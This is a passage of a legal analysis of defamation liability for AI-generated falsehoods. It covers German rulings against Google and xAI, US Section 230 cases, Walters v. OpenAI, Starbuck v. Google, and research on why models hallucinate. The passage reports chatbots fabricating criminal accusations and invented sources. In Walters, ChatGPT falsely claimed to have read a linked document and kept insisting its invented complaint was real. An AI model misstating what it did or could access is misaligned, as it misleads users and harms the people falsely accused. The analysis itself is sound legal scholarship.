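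The judges seem to have seen this difficulty. They wrote that one might consider requiring a check only after a complaint, but they did not have to decide this, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form and Google had still not compared the overview with its sources. The judges were therefore firmer about whose statement the overview was than about whether Google must act before anyone complains. They did reject Google's position that it only had to respond to obvious violations.

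### Can readers be expected to check?

Google also argued that a reasonable reader would not think it was vouching for the overview's content. It said the links showed that the summary drew on other people's pages, and that users knew not to blindly trust information from an AI.

The court accepted that users could check the links and might know they should. But a speaker generally remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, because many people read a headline without reading the article inside. The overview made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to look further. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

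That last remark shows a tension in the tool framing, because Google promoted the overview as a way to avoid reading several pages and then relied on users being willing to read them. The argument might be stronger if the text had carried a clear warning or if people used the product mainly for drafts, but the court was considering a direct answer at the top of a search page.

The court also declined to extend the search engine rules to overviews because doing so would leave a gap in the publishers' protection. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the invented claims. If Google were right that it had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to remove a false accusation that took some investigation to disprove.

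The gap argument works for the invented connections, but not for everything in the overview. Some of the other allegations may have come from customer reviews, and the publishers could in theory have pursued the reviewers. The court still attributed these allegations to Google, because Google's system had put them into words that did not appear in the reviews. It then expected Google to show that the allegations were true, and anonymous reviews were not enough.

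If Google had succeeded in calling the overview a machine's work, it would have weakened its own claim to freedom of expression. German judges must weigh a company's reputation against the speaker's freedom of expression, and some of the accusations counted as opinions, which normally receive strong protection. The court gave Google's interest less weight because the opinions came from an algorithm and did not express any person's conviction. It saw the overview mainly as a commercial service. The court thus treated Google as the speaker for the purposes of liability but gave it less protection than a newspaper columnist might have received.

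### What the injunction requires

The court ordered Google to stop making or spreading most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It also refused Google the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to companies that host other people's content. The publishers lost on two of the claims because they had not shown that one, about working with a debt collector, was false, and the other did not appear in the overviews.

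Google argued that there was nothing left to forbid because the overview had changed. The court replied that the old text might return, since the algorithm's answers vary, and that Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty. Unlike a newspaper that deletes an article, a developer of any system that generates text cannot be sure that an old answer won't return after a better one appears.

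The order is an interim injunction from a court of first instance. The judges relied partly on a sworn statement, did not hold a full trial, and did not award damages, which would normally require fault under German law. Connor reported in June that the ruling was not yet final, in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026). Google said it would appeal and described the mistakes as "specific and narrow" errors unrelated to the basic way overviews display web content, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026).

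Much of the reasoning would apply to an ordinary chatbot, which may show no links at all. The part about checking fits less well, because Google could check its overview against the pages it was based on, while a model that answers only from its training has no such list of pages. A developer could argue that this makes checking impossible. A claimant could answer that the developer chose to offer factual answers without anything to check them against.

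### Grok's post about Campact

Another German court had already attributed an AI system's words to a company, with far less explanation. On 6 August 2025, the account of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user on the social network X with a list of German organisations that supposedly relied heavily on state funding. The account included Campact, a campaigning association, and wrote that a high share of its money came from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any state money. It is funded by private donations, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, a report on the case.

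On 23 September, the Hamburg Regional Court (2025) ordered xAI not to repeat the claim. The court held that it made no difference that an AI had written the post. Users would not discount the statements for that reason, and would if anything give them more weight, because Grok's output described its statements as based on facts. The court held xAI responsible as the operator of the account, and found that xAI had "at any rate" made the statements its own by presenting them there.

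Attribution was easier than in Munich. Google's overview appeared on a page of links to other people's websites, so Google could plausibly say it was summarising them. Grok posted under its own name on an account that xAI ran, and there was no other obvious speaker. Anyone on X could also read the post, which avoided the question of whether an answer to one user in a private chat would count.

The order is a weak precedent. The court gave only a few sentences of reasoning on attribution and decided without a hearing. xAI had a chance to respond but offered nothing to show that the claim was true. Heise online noted that xAI could still challenge the injunction and that the main proceedings were pending. When its reporters later tested Grok, it correctly answered that taxes did not fund Campact, so at least that falsehood could be corrected.

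German courts have reached similar results in other areas of law. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, points to a Frankfurt ruling that accepted such liability in principle under competition law, and to a decision of the higher regional court in Hamm based on unfair-competition law. The Hamm judges allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could address the question before the Munich case reaches it. Vetrugno concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system outputs. That goes further than the rulings, since neither the Munich nor the Hamburg court had to deal with a user who supplied the falsehood. The law firm SKW Schwarz draws a more careful conclusion after comparing the Munich judgment with another recent German decision that took a different approach. It finds that the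 two share the principle that a provider loses the privileges of a neutral intermediary when a court understands the output as the provider's own statement.

### Section 230 and neutral tools

A similar question arises in American law, but companies that win on it get much more protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, quoted in a Reason magazine article on AI, forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" has supplied. This protection generally continues after the victim has complained, unlike the protection search engines get under the German rules.

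Whether a company is protected therefore depends largely on who counts as a content provider. The statute's definition covers anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Because of the words "in part", an AI company can lose its protection even if someone else helped to create the text. Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, describes a data broker case in which the court ruled against LiveRamp, a company that people accused of compiling files on them for sale. The court treated LiveRamp as a content provider because it was at least partly responsible for creating the files. Goldman, who generally favours a broad reading of Section 230, criticises the court's statement that a company loses protection if it "shapes" content, since almost every website does that to some extent.

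The best-known attempt to separate a site's own statements from its users' is the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). Roommates.com, which matched people who wanted to share a home, required users to choose from set answers about sex, sexual orientation and family status, allegedly in breach of housing discrimination law. The court denied immunity for these questions because the site had made users express preferences that the law forbids. The site would have kept its immunity for an open comment field, which the digital rights group EFF calls a "neutral tool" in its summary of the case. Users could type a discriminatory preference into such a field, but the site did not require one.

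Under the decision's test, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2008) described it, a website may lose its immunity if it "materially contributes" to the alleged illegality, but not if it merely provides neutral tools for communicating information. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, the judges gave an ordinary search engine as an example of a tool that is neutral even if someone uses it for an unlawful purpose.

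American law has a rule that protects the makers of tools, but only if the tool is neutral towards whatever makes the content unlawful. A word processor meets that condition because it records a defamatory sentence in the same way as a harmless one. ChatGPT would not have met it in Walters's case, because the accusation came from the model.

Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in 2023 that Section 230 would not protect AI chatbots, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. He was speaking during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. His remark is not binding, the case did not involve generated text, and the Supreme Court resolved it without interpreting Section 230. Other justices were wary of changing the law themselves. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, an article on the Harvard Journal of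 Law & Technology's site, quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who pointed out that the appeals courts had read the statute broadly for years and asked whether any change should come from Congress.

### The rulings on generated advertisements

The closest rulings so far concern advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors lost money in a "pump-and-dump" scheme they found through Facebook and Instagram adverts. In such schemes, promoters talk up a cheap share and then sell their own holdings. The investors alleged that the scammers used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta product that generates further text and images around an advertiser's message.

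In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in northern California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the main passage, in which Seeborg wrote that Meta's tools would not have produced the wording without the scammers' inspiration, but "that language is still the creation of Meta". A user's prompt did not by itself make the output the user's alone.

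On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a case against the same company over the same type of fraud. Those claimants complained that Meta's algorithms had shown fraudulent adverts to more people, but did not allege that its AI had written any of them. Seeborg called the distribution tools "content neutral" and held that Section 230 protected them. The difference between the two cases was whether Meta had allegedly helped to write the false statements or only to spread them.

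Goldman suggests that one can read *Bouck* as denying protection whenever a model produces something new, but keeping it for text the model copies word for word from a user or an indexed page. But Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out in an analysis for the law firm Katten that the court ruled before seeing any evidence, accepting the investors' allegations as true and making no findings of fact. Meta could still have shown that the scammers wrote the false promises themselves and that the AI only changed the layout.

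In June, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* on grounds other than Section 230. The argument that Meta had helped write the false statements had defeated its Section 230 defense, but it also defeated the investors' claim. Seeborg reasoned that if Meta had helped write false statements that led people to buy shares, the case was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute barred the investors from pursuing it under state law. Another judge followed this reasoning in two related cases in July.

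No court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative AI outputs when the legal newspaper Daily Journal published *Defamation by chatbot*. Swift's *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (January 2026) still called it an open question whether a generative model creates content or merely hosts it. Besides *Bouck*, the rulings since then have not resolved it for chatbot answers. In July, a judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google but left the novel issues open, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) nevertheless describes a trend of courts becoming more reluctant to apply the protection early in a case when claimants allege that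 AI tools materially contributed to unlawful content.

Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI had not invoked Section 230's legal shield in the suits over its chatbots. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to state expressly that AI companies have no immunity for what their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Collin Walke, an Oklahoma lawyer, told Fortune that Hawley had acted because courts were likely to extend the protection as far as they could.

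### Prompts and sources

The best argument for protecting developers is that a language model adds less than it seems to. The user chooses the subject and often the conclusion, and the facts come from other people, through training data or retrieved web pages. Search engines have long selected and shortened third-party text, and courts have treated them as neutral. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, makes a version of this argument. It relies on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which treated Twitter's recommendation algorithm as passive and indifferent to the content it delivered.

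That decision is weaker support than it looks, because it concerned whether Twitter had aided a terrorist attack, not the meaning of Section 230, and the algorithm distributed posts that users had already written. In a follow-up article, Crowell & Moring itself asks whether features that add to or modify users' content, or generate new outputs, might lose their immunity.

Another problem with the argument from sources is that it would excuse human writers too. The Daily Journal article cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also speak by rearranging words and patterns they have met before, and that this does not excuse them when the result is defamatory. If the false accusation did not exist before the model generated it, the company cannot name another provider who supplied it.

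The user's role is harder to dismiss. Reason reports that Goldman has described the user and the model as joint creators, and that the legal scholar Jess Miers has drawn attention to users who deliberately get around a model's safeguards. A person who types a false accusation and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar has supplied everything defamatory in the result, so the developer should usually keep its protection under the *Roommates.com* test. But the developer should not keep that protection merely because a user asked a question. The person who searched for Verlagshaus24, for example, added only a word that Google had suggested.

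The most difficult case is an accurate summary of a false web page. The Munich court would probably attribute it to the company, as it did with the rephrased customer reviews. An American court that followed Goldman's reading of *Bouck* might do the same, because the wording is new. But the *Roommates.com* test depends on who contributed to the illegality, and a faithful paraphrase adds nothing false. The victim can also sue the page's author, so is not left with no one to sue, which was the gap that troubled the Munich judges. Protection is therefore more reasonable for the faithful summary than for the invented claim, provided that the system makes clear whose allegation it is repeating, which an overview that opens with "Yes" does not do.

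American appeals courts may be slow to settle these questions. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that online services will now face long and expensive cases before they can get suits over users' posts dismissed. An AI developer in the same position would have to finish the case before asking an appeals court whether Section 230 covers its model's answers, and many companies would rather settle.

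## Proving fault in defamation cases

In the United States, a company can win a defamation case even if the court treats an AI output as the company's own statement, because the claimant must also prove fault. The Munich publishers obtained their injunction without showing that anyone at Google had been careless. An American claimant in their position would have had to prove what people at Google knew, or what they should have done.

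How much the claimant must prove depends on how prominent they are. A private person generally has to show negligence. A public figure has to show actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant acted out of spite. The Supreme Court introduced this standard in 1964, in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, to protect criticism of public officials, and later extended it to public figures. Evidence of actual malice must also be clear and convincing, whereas in most civil cases a claimant only has to show that something is more likely true than not.

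Someone who isn't famous may still count as a limited-purpose public figure after joining in a single public controversy, but faces the higher standard only for statements connected with that controversy. In its 2024 brief in Walters's case, OpenAI cited a Georgia decision in which one interview had been enough. If the statement concerned a matter of public interest, private people also need to prove actual malice to get punitive damages or presumed damages, which a court awards without proof of loss. Without proving actual malice, they can still recover for losses they prove.

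One reason for treating public figures differently is that they can publicly dispute false claims. Walters, for example, used his own radio show to deny the accusation. This reason applies better to newspapers than to chatbots. A newspaper's readers have some chance of hearing a denial, but nobody outside the company knows who has received a particular chatbot answer, and the person it describes may never learn of it.

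### Whose state of mind counts

Actual malice depends on what someone believed when publishing a statement, and a language model has no state of mind for a court to examine. When the defendant is an organisation, the claimant has to prove that the people responsible for the statement had the required state of mind. In *Sullivan*, the newspaper's files contained articles that contradicted an advertisement it had printed. The Supreme Court held that this did not prove actual malice, because the test was what the staff who handled the advertisement knew. By the same logic, a developer's staff do not know a fact merely because it appears in the model's training data.

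A chatbot may make a statement that no person wrote or reviewed. Nobody at OpenAI wrote the accusation against Walters or saw it before Riehl did. The company's expert said it was not technically feasible to check outputs for accuracy as they appear. In a footnote, OpenAI suggested that Walters was very unlikely ever to prove actual malice, because he was complaining about "a computer output".

If courts accepted that suggestion without limits, a company could avoid liability to public figures by having no person read what it publishes. But a court can still examine the decisions of people at the company, who choose to release a system knowing that it makes mistakes and choose what to do when someone reports one. Walters complained mainly about OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT. The claimants in two later suits rely heavily on what Google did after they complained.

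### Riehl's requests and the warnings he saw

OpenAI's brief describes the conversation in detail, though from the defendant's side. Riehl edited a gun-rights website and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, which had brought the real lawsuit. He had read the foundation's press release about the case and had a copy of the complaint.

After ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, Riehl entered the same web address again with no other text. The next reply contained an apology, was presented as based on the document, and described embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. When Riehl asked again whether ChatGPT could read the link, the reply was yes, and it named the defendant as Mark Walters. Riehl then asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT generated one that described him as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer.

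Riehl knew that Walters had never held either post. He searched online for the accusation and found nothing, and the case number ChatGPT had given him belonged to an unrelated case. He asked ChatGPT for news reports, but it replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021. He then called the head of the foundation, who told him the story was "completely made up". When Riehl questioned the answer, ChatGPT still described the document as a genuine complaint against Walters. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl needed about an hour and a half to establish that the claims were false, and he never published them.

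OpenAI had warned Riehl several times that ChatGPT's output could be wrong. It showed him a notice when he signed up, and its terms of use, which he accepted in January 2023 and again on the day of the conversation, advised users to check outputs, with human review if necessary. A line below the text box warned throughout that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl also testified that he had received "flat-out fictional" answers before.

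His testimony did not entirely help OpenAI. He said he suspected at one point that ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit against Walters in files that were not public. OpenAI replied in a footnote that no reasonable user would have thought so. But if an old friend with the real complaint in front of him could wonder about this for a while, a stranger might well have believed the accusation.

### Three grounds for the Georgia ruling

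On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case on the evidence without a trial. She gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own.

Cason first held that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. She relied on the warnings, Riehl's earlier experience of invented answers, and ChatGPT's replies that it could not open the link and had no information from that period. In a passage that Goldman quotes, she wrote that a user like Riehl would not have believed the accusation "without attempting to verify it", and she added that Riehl had not in fact believed it.

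Her second reason was that Walters had not proved fault under either standard. On negligence, he had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or of how OpenAI had fallen short. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, Cason found that the company had taken reasonable care, and mentioned its "industry-leading efforts" to reduce hallucinations and its "robust and recurrent warnings". She reasoned that if releasing an error-prone chatbot were negligent in itself, even a careful developer could not operate a language model.

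Judge Cason treated Walters as a public figure, so he would have needed to prove actual malice even if he had shown negligence. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, Walters argued that hardly any defendant could have been more aware of spreading falsehoods, since OpenAI itself stressed how often it warned users that its statements were unreliable. Cason rejected this argument. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) explains that she required awareness that the specific output was probably false, and Walters had no evidence "that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" this.

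Cason's distinction is sensible but incomplete. Every newspaper editor knows that some articles will contain mistakes, and this does not make each mistake reckless. But a developer could know more than that its model sometimes errs. Its tests might show that when a user keeps insisting that the model read a document it cannot open, it usually invents the contents. Its engineers would then have reason to think such answers were probably false without having seen any of them. Walters produced no such evidence, and the judge's focus on the specific output would leave little room for it.

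The third ground was damages. Walters admitted in his testimony that he had not been harmed, and he had told friends that the case had brought him huge media attention. He could not get punitive damages because Georgia law required him to ask for a correction first, and he had not. Presumed damages would have required proof of actual malice because the accusation concerned a matter of public interest.

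OpenAI also preserved its argument that ChatGPT had not "published" anything, but only in a footnote, where it told the court it did not need to decide the point.

### Which reasons apply to other claimants

One trial judge decided *Walters*, and other courts do not have to follow it. Some of its reasoning also depends on unusual facts. The judge found that nobody was misled because the reader knew the subject of the accusation, had the true document and recognised the error. That finding would not easily apply to an employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant and then rejects them. The finding on damages would not help a developer against a claimant who has lost customers.

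The argument based on the warnings could apply to many other cases, because every user of the service sees them. Goldman observes that if they are enough to defeat a defamation claim, "this litigation genre is moot". Cason did not go that far, because she relied both on warnings that a particular, experienced user had received and on replies that contradicted each other. The ABA Journal reports that OpenAI's expert had pointed to the same "contradictions and other red flags". A single, confidently worded answer with a general notice beneath it would give a reader less reason to doubt it.

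The reasoning on actual malice applies most widely because it does not depend on what Riehl believed. If a public figure must show that someone at the company knew about the specific output, a first-time hallucination will almost never meet that standard. The negligence ruling is less useful to other developers than it looks, since Cason heard only one side's expert. Another claimant could call an expert to describe precautions that OpenAI had not taken. Goldman also notes that measuring care against industry practice is a problem because OpenAI is large enough to set that practice itself, while a smaller company might struggle to match it.

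AEI's article supports the outcome because it rewards developers for warning users and reducing errors, and leaves journalists liable if they carelessly repeat what a chatbot tells them. This works reasonably well when the public gets the chatbot's claims through a journalist, but it does less for a defamed person whose customer or neighbour reads the answer directly and acts on it without telling anyone.

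### Starbuck's complaints to Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware on 22 October 2025. He asked for $15 million, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. His complaint lists 22 outputs from Google's AI systems between 14 August and 17 October. The outputs included claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, had been convicted of assault, and had shot a man in the leg. Several placed him at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021, and two mentioned an ex-wife who does not exist. Starbuck alleges that the sources cited for these claims were also invented. Google has not argued that any of the 22 statements was true.

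Starbuck had first complained almost two years earlier, in December 2023, when he found that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. He posted again in February 2024. Two days later, the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. That month, Google merged Bard into Gemini, its newer system.

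On the day Starbuck sued, a Google spokesperson said the issues mostly concerned Bard hallucinations that the company had "addressed in 2023". But the 22 outputs in the complaint are all from 2025. Starbuck alleges that he wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and that its legal department received both letters. The second letter arrived two days before the first output on his list.

### Why the Delaware court let the case continue

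In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Google asked the court to dismiss the suit before the two sides had exchanged evidence. Judge Adams refused on 24 July 2026 (Adams, 2026). The judge had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations as true at that stage, and Delaware requires only that a claim be "reasonably conceivable", a lower bar than the federal requirement that it be plausible. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion recorded six days later, called Delaware's pleading rules "unusually permissive".

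Google objected, among other things, that Starbuck had not identified anyone who had read the outputs. He had described two strangers who approached him in 2025. One asked whether assault allegations were true, and the other believed he had taken part in the Capitol riot. He also relied on a chatbot's reply that 2,843,917 people had received false statements about him. Google responded that Starbuck could not call its AI a habitual source of falsehoods and then trust it for this number.

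Adams held that the chatbot's figure might be correct. The court did not know whether the system kept track of its answers, and assuming that it did not would have meant drawing an inference against the claimant. That is a fair application of the rules, but the figure is poor evidence. A chatbot can make up a precise number, just as it can make up a conviction, and it normally has no access to records of other people's conversations. Google should have such records, so the exchange of evidence could show how many people the outputs reached.

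The judge treated another chatbot reply in the same way. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated a statement that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google suspected that he had used leading questions to get this reply. Adams called the theory "sensational", but she would not rule out that the system could examine its own design and had reported it correctly. She treated the reply only as possible evidence of what people at Google had done, and did not suggest that the chatbot itself could act with malice. Calvert (2026) discusses this theory in *Defamation by AI Hallucination* and asks what happens when a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker".

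A model's description of its own design is weaker evidence than an employee's confession, because the employee may have attended the meeting where managers made the decision, while the model only writes a likely answer to the question it receives. If the question assumes political bias, an admission of bias is a likely answer. Internal documents or engineers' testimony would be much stronger evidence.

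The letters to Google's legal department are stronger evidence, but Adams had not seen them. She thought they might have identified the same 22 statements and reached the people who could correct the system, who then did nothing. But the letters came before the outputs on the list, so they could at most have described similar statements that the systems had already produced. Starbuck will have to show how closely the warnings matched the later outputs. Google argued that the legal department was the wrong place to send the letters. Adams answered that there was little case law on who is responsible for an AI's output, and that running such a system is "certainly a team effort".

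Google relied heavily on *Walters*. Adams distinguished it because Cason had ruled after the parties had gathered evidence, and because Delaware law does not require a recipient to have believed the statement. It is enough that a third party would understand its defamatory meaning. Starbuck's case on fault also differed because he alleged that Google had deliberately built the bias into its AI and ignored his warnings, whereas Walters had never told OpenAI about the error before suing.

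Google also argued that its disclaimers made the outputs unbelievable and ruled out malice. It asked the judge to take note of the disclaimers, although the complaint did not mention them and Google had not attached them to its motion. She declined because she could not tell what wording had appeared, how prominent it was, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen it. She left the disclaimers' effect for later in the case.

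On damages, Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, did not let a court presume harm to his reputation. Adams found that Starbuck's allegations of emotional distress were enough under either state's law. Starbuck said he had already received death threats and feared that someone who believed the accusations would attack his family.

The ruling leaves open whether AI output can be defamatory. Google assumed for the motion that it could be, and Adams accepted the assumption "without casting any position" on whether such claims would succeed. She also did not find that anyone at Google had acted with malice, which Starbuck still has to prove by clear and convincing evidence. There appears to have been no further ruling by early December 2026.

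### A tool in the developer's hands

At the start of her opinion, Adams described a new frontier in which AI tools are "allegedly employed to effectuate the defamatory ends of their makers". Her wording casts the developer as the one using the tool and the person typing the question as only the audience. This reverses the usual meaning of the tool framing. When OpenAI compared ChatGPT to a spellchecker, it meant that the user was using the tool and was responsible for the text.

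Her version would solve the problem of the missing state of mind. If a company deliberately trained a model to accuse its critics of crimes, nobody would need to ask what the model knew, because it would be an instrument, like the pen used to write a libelous letter. The people who designed the system would have the intent, even if they had never seen the particular accusation.

But the sentence describes Starbuck's allegation, not a court finding, and it fits few false outputs. OpenAI had no known motive to invent an embezzlement charge against a radio host. In an ordinary hallucination, neither the developer nor the user wants the falsehood, so calling the system either party's instrument does not show who was at fault. In these cases, the most promising evidence against a company is usually what it did after someone told it about the error.

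### Liability after notice

The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that even a public figure may be able to prove actual malice if a developer receives a specific and credible complaint about a false accusation and then makes no reasonable effort to stop its program from repeating it. The complaint matters because the developer's staff usually do not know beforehand that the program is producing the accusation. Volokh adds that a private person who suffered real losses might also sue over negligent design, without having complained first.

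When Cason let Walters's case against OpenAI go forward in January 2024, the Volokh Conspiracy post *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* referred readers to the article for more on these questions. Walters could not use the argument about notice because OpenAI first learned of the mistake when he sued.

A complaint does not by itself prove that a company knew an output was false. American courts have long held that a person's bare denial does not prove that a publisher knew a story was false, since people also deny true accusations. If a developer deleted every disputed statement, people could have true ones removed too. Someone who wants to use a complaint later to prove knowledge should therefore identify the exact output and explain how to check it. Checking can be easier for a chatbot's output than for a newspaper story. For example, if the output cites an article that does not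 exist, the company can confirm that without investigating the claimant's life.

It is harder to decide what the company must then do. A newspaper can delete a false sentence from its website, but a language model generates its answers on request, so there is no stored sentence to delete. The billions of numerical settings behind one false answer also affect the model's answers on many other subjects. Developers can train the model further on corrected information, but this may fix the answer to one question and not to the same question worded differently. They can also add a filter that checks answers before users see them. A narrow filter may miss a paraphrase, while one that blocks a person's name will also suppress true information about them and about anyone else with that name.

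Sometimes a false output does not recur, which leaves no specific statement to remove. Riehl and Walters could not reproduce the embezzlement story the next day, so if Walters had complained, OpenAI might have found nothing to correct except a general tendency to invent the contents of documents. The accusations Starbuck listed, by contrast, kept returning in new forms, and a filter for claims about the Capitol riot would not have caught the one about the shooting. But repeated accusations about one person might justify blocking all answers about that person's criminal record until engineers found the cause.

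Google argued that Starbuck's complaint should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding rule that required this so early in a case. A court will probably have to consider how the problem could have been fixed before finding anyone liable, since staff who tried a sensible fix and failed are less reckless than staff who ignored the letter. How easily a company can fix the problem may also depend on the product. A company can stop showing an AI summary for a particular name and keep the ordinary search results, which is much simpler than changing what a model generates in conversation.

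### Keene and Wolf River Electric

A federal case in Chicago may test these arguments. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), on the litigation blog Bot Mutiny, reports that Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of the case to proceed in September 2026 and that Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. He is treated as a limited-purpose public figure, so he too must prove actual malice.

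Keene says he complained to Google twice in May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that the company privately apologised for an "unknown error". He alleges that in June 2026 an overview again described him as serving life without parole. This allegation especially helps his case because the new statement closely matched one he had already reported. Other overviews from 2026 allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Keene denies that he sold guns or was a kingpin, but a complaint about a life sentence would not necessarily have alerted Google to those claims.

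Google argued in January that its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not take its overviews as fact, according to *Google* (2026), a report by Mealey's. As in Delaware, the judge did not resolve this question at the dismissal stage, because the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared. Google had not yet answered the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it. The amount sought is unclear, because the complaint's first page seeks at least $2.5 million and a later passage appears to seek $250 million.

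Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has the kind of evidence that Walters lacked. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River.

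Unlike Riehl, these customers apparently believed what they read and acted on it, so Google could not argue that the reader disbelieved the output. Wolf River can also try to measure its loss from the cancelled contracts. If the court treats Wolf River as a private claimant, the company will not have to prove actual malice to recover that loss, but it will still have to prove negligence. For that, it may need expert evidence on reasonable precautions, which Walters never supplied.

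Wolf River sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. Google then moved the case to federal court, where a judge scheduled a pretrial conference for 23 July 2025, according to *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (Mealey's, 2025). The case does not appear to have produced a judgment on fault, and no American court appears to have awarded damages against an AI developer for a defamatory hallucination.

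## Showing that a false output could have been avoided

Mark Walters lost on negligence partly because he had no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. To do better, a claimant has to name a precaution that would probably have prevented the false output and show that its benefits would have outweighed its burdens.

Negligence and design-defect claims both depend on whether the false output could have been avoided. A developer has taken reasonable care if no sensible precaution would have stopped the error, and in American design-defect cases the claimant generally has to describe a reasonable alternative design. That might be a wider base for a ladder, and for a chatbot it is often abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer or says it does not know. A claimant who complains that a model rarely abstains is also challenging its design, as *Garcia* allowed,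 rather than a particular sentence. Public figures must still prove actual malice, even if they show that a precaution existed.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations have ordinary statistical causes and that the industry's own tests keep them going. Developers sometimes describe hallucinations instead as an unpredictable side effect of the technology. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

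Some errors begin in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but it cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's. If a birthday appears only once in the text, the model has little evidence of the date. Kalai and colleagues show that even if every sentence in the training text is true, a model fresh from pretraining should get such facts wrong at a rate at least as high as the share of them that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays.

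The proof compares writing statements with the easier task of sorting them into valid and invalid ones. A model's probabilities can be used to sort them, because the model should give valid statements a higher probability than invalid ones. The model's rate of false statements when writing is at least roughly twice its rate of sorting mistakes.

Kalai and colleagues argue that falsehoods persist through the later stages of training because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it is unsure. They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a falsehood.

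A language model can guess even when told to answer only if it knows. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

With this argument, a claimant can present a false output as the result of a choice about what to reward rather than an accident. But the argument concerns incentives across the whole field, and does not show how OpenAI trained any version of ChatGPT or how many falsehoods would disappear if the incentives changed. A claimant would need the developer's training and testing records for that. The paper is more useful as evidence of what developers knew, since OpenAI could hardly claim to be unaware of the problem after its own researchers published an explanation and a proposed remedy.

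### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy is to change the scoring. The tester picks a confidence threshold, *t*, and states it in the question. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. A wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so to get a high score, a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold *t*.

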